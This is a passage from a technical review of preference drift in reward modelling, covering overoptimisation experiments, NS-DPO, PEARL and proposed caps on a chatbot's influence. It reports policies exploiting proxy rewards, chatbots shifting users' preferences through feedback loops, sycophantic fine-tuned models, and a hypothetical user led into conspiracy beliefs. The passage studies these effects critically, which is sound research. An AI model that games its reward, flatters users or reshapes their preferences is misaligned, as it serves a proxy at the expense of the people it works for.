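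One likely reason benchmark accuracy can predict training results poorly is input shift. A benchmark tests the reward model on stored answers, but training uses it only on answers from the current policy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. A reward model may also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy alone predicted training results poorly, but a measure that also checks the reward model's reasoning correlated with them at 0.947 on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its test of individual users' preferences gives better predictions than other benchmarks.

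These correlations help a developer choose a reward model today, but the developer would need people to judge the same chatbots again in a year to learn whether the choice was still right.

### An unchanging model in place of people

A reward model can also fail during training when nobody's preferences have changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated this failure by replacing people with a fixed scoring model, whose score they call the gold reward:

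1. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, labels 100,000 pairs of answers. It always prefers the one it scores higher.
2. The researchers fit a smaller reward model, the proxy, to 90% of these labels and keep the rest for testing.
3. They optimise answers for the proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.
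4. They track the gold reward of the resulting answers.

At first both scores rise. Then the gold reward falls while the proxy's score keeps rising, which is overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold reward follows these curves closely:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β depend on the proxy, and log is the natural logarithm. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n would peak at 1 when d = 2 and return to zero at d = 4. Reaching the peak would mean choosing the best of about 150 answers.

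Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate one cause. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In a real project, a developer who saw people reject ever longer answers might conclude that people's tastes had changed. That can't be the explanation in the experiment, because the gold model applies the same rule throughout.

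Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment did not produce an explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

The same formula gives a prediction for repeated rounds of RLHF. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and refits the proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

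k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Repeating the process for k rounds therefore adds βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The gains can be added up only because every round optimizes for the same gold reward. If raters' preferences changed between rounds, an improvement under the earlier preferences might be a loss under the later ones.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the labels and what people really want. The set-up also leaves out momentary inconsistency, since the gold model never gives the same pair two different labels.

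### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly. A fixed gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers from a policy with 410 million parameters. Each of four rounds added labels for 1,000 instructions, fitted a proxy with 70 million parameters and trained the policy against it. Most results cover eight repetitions with different random seeds. The researchers varied three choices:

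| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the proxy | The latest round only, all rounds together, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds together gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward for training | The latest proxy, the average or minimum of all proxies' scores, or one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
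| Starting policy | The original policy, the latest one, or a blend | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

After one round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. When each round restarted training from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive at that divergence by the fourth round for every method of combining labels. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them. When each round continued from the latest policy instead, early damage persisted, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

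The advantage of combining all the labels probably comes mainly from having more of them. By the fourth round, the proxy trained on all the labels had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000, which is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues observed with different models. Wolf and colleagues also attribute the advantage to the amount of data. When they kept the amount constant, a proxy trained on a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than one trained on the latest labels alone.

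None of this shows that old human labels stay useful. The gold model would label every old pair the same way again, so labels from round one are as valid in round four as new ones. If real raters had changed their minds before the last round, three quarters of the combined labels would be out of date.

The gold model's scores also can't shift toward the policy's style, because scoring an answer doesn't change the model. The simulation therefore rules out both preference drift and induced preferences, so its success isn't evidence that either is rare. Researchers could make the simulated rater change between rounds, but they would have to decide how it changes.

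### A benchmark with dates

A time-aware benchmark would keep the questions with lasting answers and add pairs of answers that people judge again each year. For each pair, it would record the date and the share of raters who chose each answer, instead of marking one answer correct. Some raters would judge the same pair twice within a few days, to measure ordinary inconsistency, and others would agree to avoid chatbots between the yearly rounds.

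Suppose a company fits a reward model in January that always favours short answers, and leaves it unchanged. In December, raters who use the chatbot choose the long answer 90% of the time, while raters who have avoided chatbots choose it 45% of the time.

| Accuracy of the January reward model | January labels | December labels, chatbot users | December labels, unexposed raters |
|---|---|---|---|
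| Mathematics and facts | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Long against short answers | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Highest possible accuracy on long against short | 60% | 90% | 55% |

A benchmark limited to mathematics and facts would show no problem. The second row shows that the model has become outdated for chatbot users but still does as well as any fixed choice could for unexposed raters. If the company had randomly assigned people to the groups, the gap between the groups would reflect the chatbot's influence.

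Published studies use parts of this design. *Drift Happens* (2026) reports tests on later periods in a grid, with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period. Meta's tests of its reward models and the kidney-choice tests in *Moral Change or Noise?* follow much the same plan.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example of monitoring, warns of "labeler drift" as new people join and experienced ones change their criteria. The researchers tracked a preference rate during the project and found that it stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is mildly reassuring for summaries, though an overall rate can hide changes that cancel out.

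Raw verdicts can mislead without such monitoring. A typical model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet Chen and colleagues report that, across all votes, visitors called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so those figures alone would not reveal the improvement. Besides adjusting such figures with unchanged reference models, the researchers suggest asking raters both which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable, and reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one.

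They also propose an experiment on exposure. Some people would use a stronger AI system and others a weaker one for similar tasks. Both groups would then rate the same saved answers, and a follow-up would check whether any difference lasted.

PPE could be a starting point for a dated benchmark. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect new votes at any time to reflect newer models and changes in preference. But separating label drift from input shift would also require visitors to vote again on some of the original 16,038 pairs.

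## When is the assumption harmless?

Fresh votes on old pairs could show that preferences have moved without showing that the company needs to do anything about it. A reward model that ignores dates can still be good enough in these situations:

- The drift is small beside the random error in the labels.
- Both answers gain or lose the same amount, so the reward margin doesn't change.
- The margin changes, but the same answer still wins.
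- The company retrains much faster than preferences change, and its chatbot isn't causing the change.

### How far back should the data go?

Discarding old labels makes an estimate more current but noisier. Suppose a company collects 1,000 labels a month comparing the long and short answers. To estimate what share of raters prefer the long one today, it averages the labels from the last k months.

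When the share is near 50%, a single label has a variance of 0.25, so chance contributes 0.25/1,000k, or 0.00025/k, to the squared error. If the share moves steadily by d a month, the labels are on average (k − 1)/2 months out of date. The expected squared error is therefore

0.00025/k + (d(k − 1)/2)²

Adding a month shrinks the first term and increases the second. The table gives the square root of their sum, which is the typical error in percentage points.

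| Months of labels | Drift of 0.1 points a month | Drift of 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 3.54 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 5.52 |
| 24 | 1.19 | 11.50 |

The best window is about eight months for the slower drift and two for the faster one. With the slower drift, using only the latest month would give more than twice the error of pooling the whole year, and even pooling two years would give less error than the latest month alone. With the faster drift, pooling a year would be a serious mistake, but dropping the previous month's labels would still be slightly worse than keeping them. The latest month is best by itself only when drift is very fast, as in the running example, where the rise is about 4.5 points a month.

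The company doesn't know d in advance, but it can estimate it roughly from a year of labels. The standard error of the estimated slope would be about 0.13 points a month, so the company could easily detect a drift of one point a month but would usually miss a drift of 0.1 points a month. Missing the slower drift does little harm, because pooling the year's labels is then close to the best the company can do.

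The best window is longer when there are fewer labels. If the 1,000 monthly labels were split evenly among ten kinds of question that the company wanted to track separately, each kind would have 100 a month, and the best windows would be about four months for the faster drift and 17 for the slower one. A reward model has to learn far more than one share, so discarding data can hurt it more than the table suggests. In the gold-reward experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so a company that kept only the latest month's 1,000 labels might have no usable reward model.

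The calculation assumes steady drift, and an abrupt change gives a different answer. If new instructions raised the share by ten points three months ago, an estimate from the last three months of labels has a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 7.5 for an estimate from the whole year. If the instructions raised it by only one point, both estimates have a typical error of about 0.9 points, and the one from the whole year is very slightly better.

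### Changes that leave the choice alone

If raters become stricter and take half a point off every answer to a prompt, the margins between answers stay the same. The trained policy also stays the same, because the half point cancels out of the formula Son and colleagues use to link reward and policy.

When raters become stricter, the assumption is harmless only if a company uses scores to compare answers to the same prompt and the raters lower those answers' scores equally. If the company sends every answer scoring below 3 to a human for review, stricter raters will change how many answers it sends. If raters take 0.5 off long answers and 0.3 off short ones, a long answer's margin over a short one falls by 0.2.

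A change in the margin may not matter either. Suppose the share choosing the long answer falls from 90% to 60%, the starting model writes either answer equally often, and τ is 0.1. A policy trained on the old labels almost always writes the long answer, and one trained on the new labels writes it 98% of the time. The difference is small because such a weak penalty turns any clear preference into near-certainty. With a stronger penalty of τ = 1, the two policies would write the long answer 90% and 60% of the time.

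When raters are almost evenly split, a drift that would be hard to see in a month's labels can reverse what the chatbot should do. If the share who prefer the long answer falls from 52% to 48%, the policy with τ = 0.1 should go from writing it 69% of the time to 31%, and the policy with τ = 0.02 should go from 98% to 2%. For a matter like length, missing the change usually does little harm, since 48% of raters still prefer the answer they get.

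### Retraining often enough

Suppose the share moves by one point a month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the company retrains every three months on fresh labels, the chatbot is never much more than three points behind. After two years without retraining, it would be 24 points behind, enough to turn a 60% majority into a minority.

Real preferences may change more slowly than that. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. The 530 who took part, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models fine-tuned on the old ratings to the original model and to one given personal information in its prompt.

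This is some of the best evidence that old labels can stay useful, but the experiment compared them with no additional labels, not with new ones, so it can't show how much value the old labels had lost. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants returned, and they may not be typical of the rest. The fine-tuned models were also more verbose, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The old ratings may have kept some of their value because people still enjoyed flattery, which Kirk and colleagues warn could be bad for them in the long run.

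### Evidence of stability

Labels are most reliable when the question has a clear answer. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that much preference data is unreliable, accept the usual assumption as a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold settled views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many comparisons between a clearly better response and a clearly worse one meet these conditions.

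*Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports an extreme case of consistent labelling. Its author labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, and labelled recurring phrases again weeks or months later without a record of the earlier decisions. The two sets of labels agreed on 99.3% of parts of speech and 100% of decisions about which word each word depends on. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

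A task can also have a stable part and an unstable one. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its causal function. Months later, the reader put the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. The reader and the interval were the same for both parts, so the difference probably comes from how much interpretation each part needs.

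Both studies rely on one expert, but agreement between people can also depend on interpretation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators agreed more about whether two responses had a similar form (0.61) than about whether they had a similar meaning (0.33), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

None of these tasks required people to say what they liked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did repeat their choices between chatbot answers, and strong preferences appeared steadier than slight ones. But there were only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, so the difference could be due to chance.

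A company might also worry that asking people about their preferences changes those preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 questioned participants for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead. Everyone then answered test questions, and the share saying "yes" to each one was similar whether or not GPT-4 had questioned them. Many of the questions divided participants, so the shares could have shifted.

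The study could have detected only a large shift on any single question. It had 388 participants, but the comparison on articles, for example, involved 92 people whom GPT-4 had questioned and 30 who had written a description. With groups of that size, the share saying "yes" to a question would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller shift in the same direction on many questions might be visible, but Li and colleagues report no statistical test. They also compared different people rather than the same people before and after, so opposite changes could have cancelled out. The study is also a weak test of influence because GPT-4 asked questions without arguing for anything.

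Other reports of stability rest on tests with even less statistical power. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a trial of an AI assistant for doctors, found no significant trend in ratings over five days among the ten participants who rated the assistant every day. With so few people, the study could reliably detect an average change between the first and last day only if it was about as large as the standard deviation of individual changes. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a rise.

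A larger study did find a change after conversations no longer than those with GPT-4. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people analysed, talking to the AI made them more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

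The two sets of results are compatible. Answering questions about articles may well not change people's reading tastes, while a supportive conversation changes how they feel about having another. Participants in the supportive conversations may have learnt that the AI was better at giving support than they had expected. In that case, their underlying wish for support stayed the same, even though the choice that a company would record changed.

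### Where a fixed reward fails

Averages are a poor guide when people disagree about values. If 52% of raters prefer one approach to a question about abortion and 48% prefer another, strong optimisation gives nearly everybody the first. If opinion then drifts by a few points, the same optimisation would give nearly everybody the second. Choosing the wrong answer length is a minor mistake, but people on both sides of the abortion question may object strongly to the other approach, and vote shares don't measure how strongly.

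Labels on such questions can also depend on wording. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 281 cases in which one person had rated two prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. If the phrasing of a company's prompts changes from one round to the next, its harm labels could change even though nobody's values have. Retests on identical items would not detect this problem, just as they would not detect that an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

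A chatbot that adapts to one person over a long period is harder to keep up to date than one trained on everybody's labels. Suppose a user supplies 20 ratings a month and the probability that she chooses a long answer moves by five points a month. Even with the best window of ratings, about three months, an estimate of that probability is typically off by eight points. In a pooled dataset, another user's move towards short answers might offset hers, but a personal model has only her ratings. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the kidney-choice study, fits this pattern. Models fitted to each person had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, while the gap was only five points for a single model fitted to everyone. However, the shared model made more errors for both groups.

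Frequent retraining keeps labels up to date, but it doesn't help when the chatbot itself is changing users' preferences. In the earlier illustration, each version overshoots users' taste by 0.1 and their taste never returns. If users move halfway towards a version's style in a year, annual retraining shifts their taste by 0.050 a year. Monthly retraining shifts it by 0.067, because the chatbot moves ahead again before they have caught up. The monthly labels would be more recent, and every version would look equally close to what users currently want. Similarly, if a company had surveyed the participants in the 28-day study after a month of personal conversations, it would have accurately measured how much they currently wanted to confide in an AI, including the increase caused by those conversations.

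## How can reward learning allow for change?

The simplest way to follow a change in preferences is to collect new labels more often. A learning method can also allow for change directly, but it has to assume something about how preferences change.

| Approach | Change it assumes | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Labels stay useful up to a certain age | Drops older labels |
| Restart | Preferences change abruptly, at a detectable date | Discards everything from before that date |
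| Exponential weights | Labels lose value gradually | Counts each older period a little less |
| Assistive bandit | People are discovering fixed tastes | Treats early choices as experiments |
| Time-varying IRL | A few goals gain or lose importance | Estimates each goal's weight over time |
| Surprise-based learning | Some people change at unknown dates | Tries other options after poor predictions |

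### Counting recent labels for more

Windows and restarts treat a label as either fully valid or worthless. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), the method that Son and colleagues propose, instead lowers a label's weight with age. It starts from the Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward depends on the date t:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ at t) = σ( r(x, y⁺, t) − r(x, y⁻, t) )

A separate reward for every date would take too much data to estimate, so NS-DPO estimates only the reward at the current date T. Older labels count as weaker evidence about it. Let hᵢ be the reward margin that the policy implies for comparison i, as in ordinary DPO, and tᵢ the comparison's date. The method maximises

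L(π) = Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ)

Here γ discounts older labels, not later rewards, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

With γ = 0.95, labels from the latest period have a weight of 1, labels from the period before that have a weight of 0.95, and so on. If every period supplies the same number of labels, the weights add up to the equivalent of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 periods at full weight, so the method has a memory of roughly 20 periods. The cut-off is gradual, and labels from 20 periods ago still have a weight of 0.36. The same discount can mean a memory of three weeks if a period is a day, or of nearly two years if it is a month.

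In the earlier example, the share of raters choosing the long answer fell from 90% to 20% halfway through the data, and pooling the data gave an estimate of 55%. If the data cover 100 periods, a discount of 0.95 per period gives an estimate of 25%.

The method's guarantee depends on a limit on drift. Son and colleagues assume that the parameters of the best policy move a total distance of at most B over the whole record. One large jump can use up this allowance, as can many small steps, and a preference that shifts and then returns uses it twice. With d parameters, their theorem sets

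γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

In their synthetic test, d is 8, T is 101 and the preferences move a distance of about 3.1, which gives a γ of 0.94.

The theorem bounds the regret, meaning how much less current reward the trained policy earns than the best one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

d√B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. Halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods for a fixed reward need only four times as many. The proof also requires labels from every period, so n grows with time. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows too, and more data need not shrink the bound. A developer would have to know B in advance, and the proof covers only simple policies built from a weighted sum of fixed features, not a whole language model.

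### Drift made by switching reward models

No real rater changed their mind in the experiments on NS-DPO. In one, Son and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods. One reward model, PairRM, labelled the comparisons before a chosen date, and another, ArmoRM, labelled the rest. The 500 test comparisons had ArmoRM's labels. With a discount of 0.95, the new labels receive most of the weight at all three dates that the researchers tried:

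| Periods since the change | New labels as a share of the data | New labels' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 35 | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 20% | 65% |
| 10 (not tested) | 10% | 40% |

When the change came late and the reward models disagreed on most comparisons, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that ignore dates. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer. One limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that old labels keep most of the weight until about 14 periods after a change.

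NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when preferences were stable, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have drifted. That conclusion is too strong, because discounting older data adds random error when preferences are stable. Over 100 stable periods, a discount of 0.95 makes a simple average as noisy as one based on about 39 periods, which raises its random error by about 60%. The model may have had more labels than it needed, and 500 test comparisons could easily miss a loss of a percentage point or two. The loss would be larger for a company with little data.

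A second experiment simulated gradual change by moving from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO stayed above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. Adding the date to the prompt, the most obvious way to make a fixed reward depend on time, barely helped. This may be because the test date never appeared in training.

In a third experiment, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO was over ten points more accurate than DPO when the change was gradual. But the printed formula is reversed, so the labels jump to safety after a third of the record, drift back to helpfulness and then jump to safety again. Unless the researchers used a corrected version, they did not test a gradual shift. When the change was abrupt, they calculated the discount from the date of the change, but a company that knew that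 date could simply discard the older labels.

### People who are learning what they like

A new user may not know whether long or short answers will serve her better. Her choices will change as she finds out, even if her underlying tastes stay the same. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In their version, a robot helps a person who learns from the payoffs, but the robot sees only her choices.

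They find that people who do better alone don't always do better with help, because some ways of choosing reveal more about the payoffs. Suppose long answers satisfy a user 90% of the time and short ones 60%. Ana asks for the same kind again after a good answer and switches after a bad one. Ben tries each kind five times, then sticks with whichever satisfied him more often.

| User | Satisfied in the long run, alone | Satisfied in the long run, with an assistant |
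|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 90% |
| Ben | 86% on average | 86% on average |

Each of Ana's choices shows whether the previous answer was good, so an assistant can eventually learn that long answers suit her and always give them. Ben's choices show only his final verdict, which is wrong about 14% of the time, and the assistant has no evidence it could use to correct it.

The assistant must know how each person learns. If it assumed Ana's tastes were settled, it would treat her frequent switches as inconsistency. Chan and colleagues support their theory with proof-of-concept experiments. Their model suits a user's first weeks with a chatbot better than a change in what she values, because the payoffs in the model stay fixed.

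### Goals that rise and fall

Inverse reinforcement learning can also let the reward itself change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes a method by Ashwood and colleagues (2022) for animals whose goals shift through fatigue, satiation or curiosity. Each goal has a map g that gives every place s a reward, and the weights α on the maps change smoothly over time. With two goals,

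r(s, t) = α₁(t)g₁(s) + α₂(t)g₂(s)

A thirsty mouse might give most weight to the map for water, then shift towards the map for shelter once it has drunk. In a maze with 100 places, a reward that could change freely at each of 500 steps would have 50,000 unknown values, while two fixed maps with changing weights have only 1,200 (200 for the maps and 1,000 for the weights).

This structure is necessary because changing rewards are even harder to identify than fixed ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that ambiguity can arise at every time step. In the earlier bridge example, imaginary likes and dislikes could cancel out and leave a driver's behaviour unchanged. If the reward may vary, these likes and dislikes can also differ from one moment to the next, so a driver with constant tastes could appear to have changing ones. The paper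 narrows the possibilities by favouring rewards that switch rarely or share a few features, but the observed routes alone can't confirm these assumptions about the driver.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* reports that Ashwood and colleagues' method predicted animal behaviour better than earlier methods, but good predictions don't prove that the method found the animal's real goals. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers changing rewards, but only when the states form a discrete set, such as the squares of a grid. Chatbot conversations rarely return to exactly the same state, though a company could still borrow the idea by giving detail, accuracy and warmth separate weights that can each change over time. A new taste for detail would then not make old evidence about accuracy less useful.

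### Responding to surprise

Recency weights reduce the value of every old label equally, even if most users haven't changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a method that forgets mainly where its predictions fail. A small reward model chooses between answers from language models that stay unchanged:

1. For each answer, it predicts the user's rating μ and calculates an uncertainty σ, which is high for kinds of answer it has rarely tried.
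2. It shows the answer with the highest μ + 4εσ, where ε is a running average of its errors for that user.
3. If the user's rating differs from the prediction by more than ε, it raises its uncertainty about answers with similar features.
4. It updates ε to 0.3 times the old value plus 0.7 times the new error.

Suppose the running average of prediction errors is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next prediction is off by 0.6. The average rises to 0.45, which makes the bonus for trying uncertain answers 4.5 times as large. After two more errors of 0.1, the average falls to 0.13.

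A rating can be surprising even when the person's preferences haven't changed. Errors often exceed their average anyway, and step 3 took effect in about 40% of interactions. The main tests used PRISM, the dataset in which one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy trained the model on half of each user's data, then simulated drift by inverting some users' ratings, so that their best answer became their worst. They compared PEARL with a "greedy" model that also learned from new ratings but always showed the answer with the highest predicted rating.

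| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL's average rating after ten passes | Greedy model's average rating after ten passes | PEARL's lead after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | −0.013 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | +0.004 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | +0.047 |

With no inverted ratings, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy model 0.684, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model that never updated did much worse under drift. When 75% of users had changed, it scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for random choice.

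The ten passes repeat the same interactions, and each user had only about three. A single pass is closer to real use, and with one pass PEARL had a clear advantage only when 75% of users had changed. When 50% had changed, it scored 0.544, barely above the 0.541 for random choice.

PEARL also beat other ways of forgetting when half the users had changed. After ten passes, the best restart method scored 0.621, the best discount method 0.614 and the best sliding window 0.560. However, the windows held at most 1,000 interactions and there were 1,500 users, so they averaged less than one interaction per user.

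The simulated change doesn't quite match the problem that PEARL is meant to solve. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who comes to want detailed answers but still values accuracy. Inverting all of a user's ratings would also reverse any preference for accuracy, so the test covers a complete change in some users rather than a partial change within each one. In another test, 75% of users changed gradually over three passes. Selective forgetting (step 3) added almost nothing there, as PEARL finished with 0.641 with it and 0.639 without it.

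*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes giving the reward model a person's choices as examples instead of retraining it. That makes adaptation faster, but a developer must still decide how far back the examples should go.

### When the newest preferences are induced

Giving recent labels more weight assumes that later preferences should count for more than earlier ones. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what it means to align with a person whose preferences change.

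Newer labels aren't always better evidence. *Moral Change or Noise?* warns that if moral preferences are unstable, data from a single session may capture only what people preferred in that session. Discounting older labels gives the latest session the most weight, even if it was no more representative than the earlier ones.

The problem is worse when the chatbot caused the change, because a discount gives little weight to the older evidence that could reveal the feedback loop. Suppose a company has 20 months of labels from before its chatbot's release and 60 months from after. The older labels make up 25% of the data, but with a monthly discount of 0.95 they carry only 3% of the weight.

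In the earlier illustration of a feedback loop, training overshoots users' taste by 0.1, and the chatbot pulls their taste 90% of the way from where it started towards the chatbot's style. If labels reflecting the original taste always carried 25% of the weight, the chatbot would settle 0.31 away from that taste, compared with 0.79 if they carried 3%.

A surprise-based method could have the same effect on one person. If months of long answers change a user's taste, her new ratings will contradict the model's predictions. The model will then become less certain about the kinds of answer from which it learned her original taste.

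A company can discount old labels in training without deleting them. It could save the labels that people gave before they used the chatbot and test each new version against both those and the latest ones. A widening gap between the two results would show that preferences or labels had changed, though not why. Storing the labels is cheap, but they cover only the prompts and answers of their time, and similar ones will be hard to collect later because nearly all new raters will have used a chatbot already. Training on some of the saved labels could also limit the feedback loop in which the chatbot influences the preferences it is trained on, though it would also hold back changes that people welcome.

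### Limits on influence

Comparing users with a randomly chosen unexposed group can show how much of a change the chatbot caused. Kanwal and Tran propose using this kind of comparison to limit a system's influence. They measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, then cap both the distance at each step and its total over time.

Suppose the company measures influence as the gap between the share of chatbot users who choose the long answer and the share in the unexposed group. If the total allowance is 60 point-months, a constant gap of five points would use it up in a year, and a gap of 30 points would use it up in two months. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so a system could move people all the way to the cap in a single step.

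Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be a better standard for educational software than no intervention, and accept that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They offer no experiments, but the randomised studies of X's feed and of emotional support from AI show that researchers can detect influence by using comparison groups. The main drawback is that enough people must go without a useful product for long enough to measure the effect. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point difference can take about 1,250 independent judgements per group.

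The company could also ask people whether they endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran would require that people, looking back at the end, not strongly prefer a different course that was readily available. This test could identify cases where a user regrets coming to depend on a chatbot. It would not protect Bob, who would endorse the conspiracy theories once he believed them, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with limits on influence and on false beliefs.

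Asking people beforehand as well would help, since a change they accept both before and after is easier to defend than one they accept only afterwards. Surveys cost less than withholding the chatbot, but their results can depend on how the company words and orders the questions. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that asking about preferences also helps form them.

Even a good comparison group may leave the company unsure whose labels to use. Suppose 90% of chatbot users choose the long answer, compared with 50% of people who have never used the chatbot. The users may have learned what suits them, as in the assistive bandit, or they may have grown used to what the chatbot gave them. The company could let some of the non-users try equal numbers of long and short answers for a few weeks, then ask them again which they prefer. If most of them came to prefer long answers, the users more likely learned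 what suits them. If they stayed evenly split, the users' preference more likely came from months of one-sided exposure.
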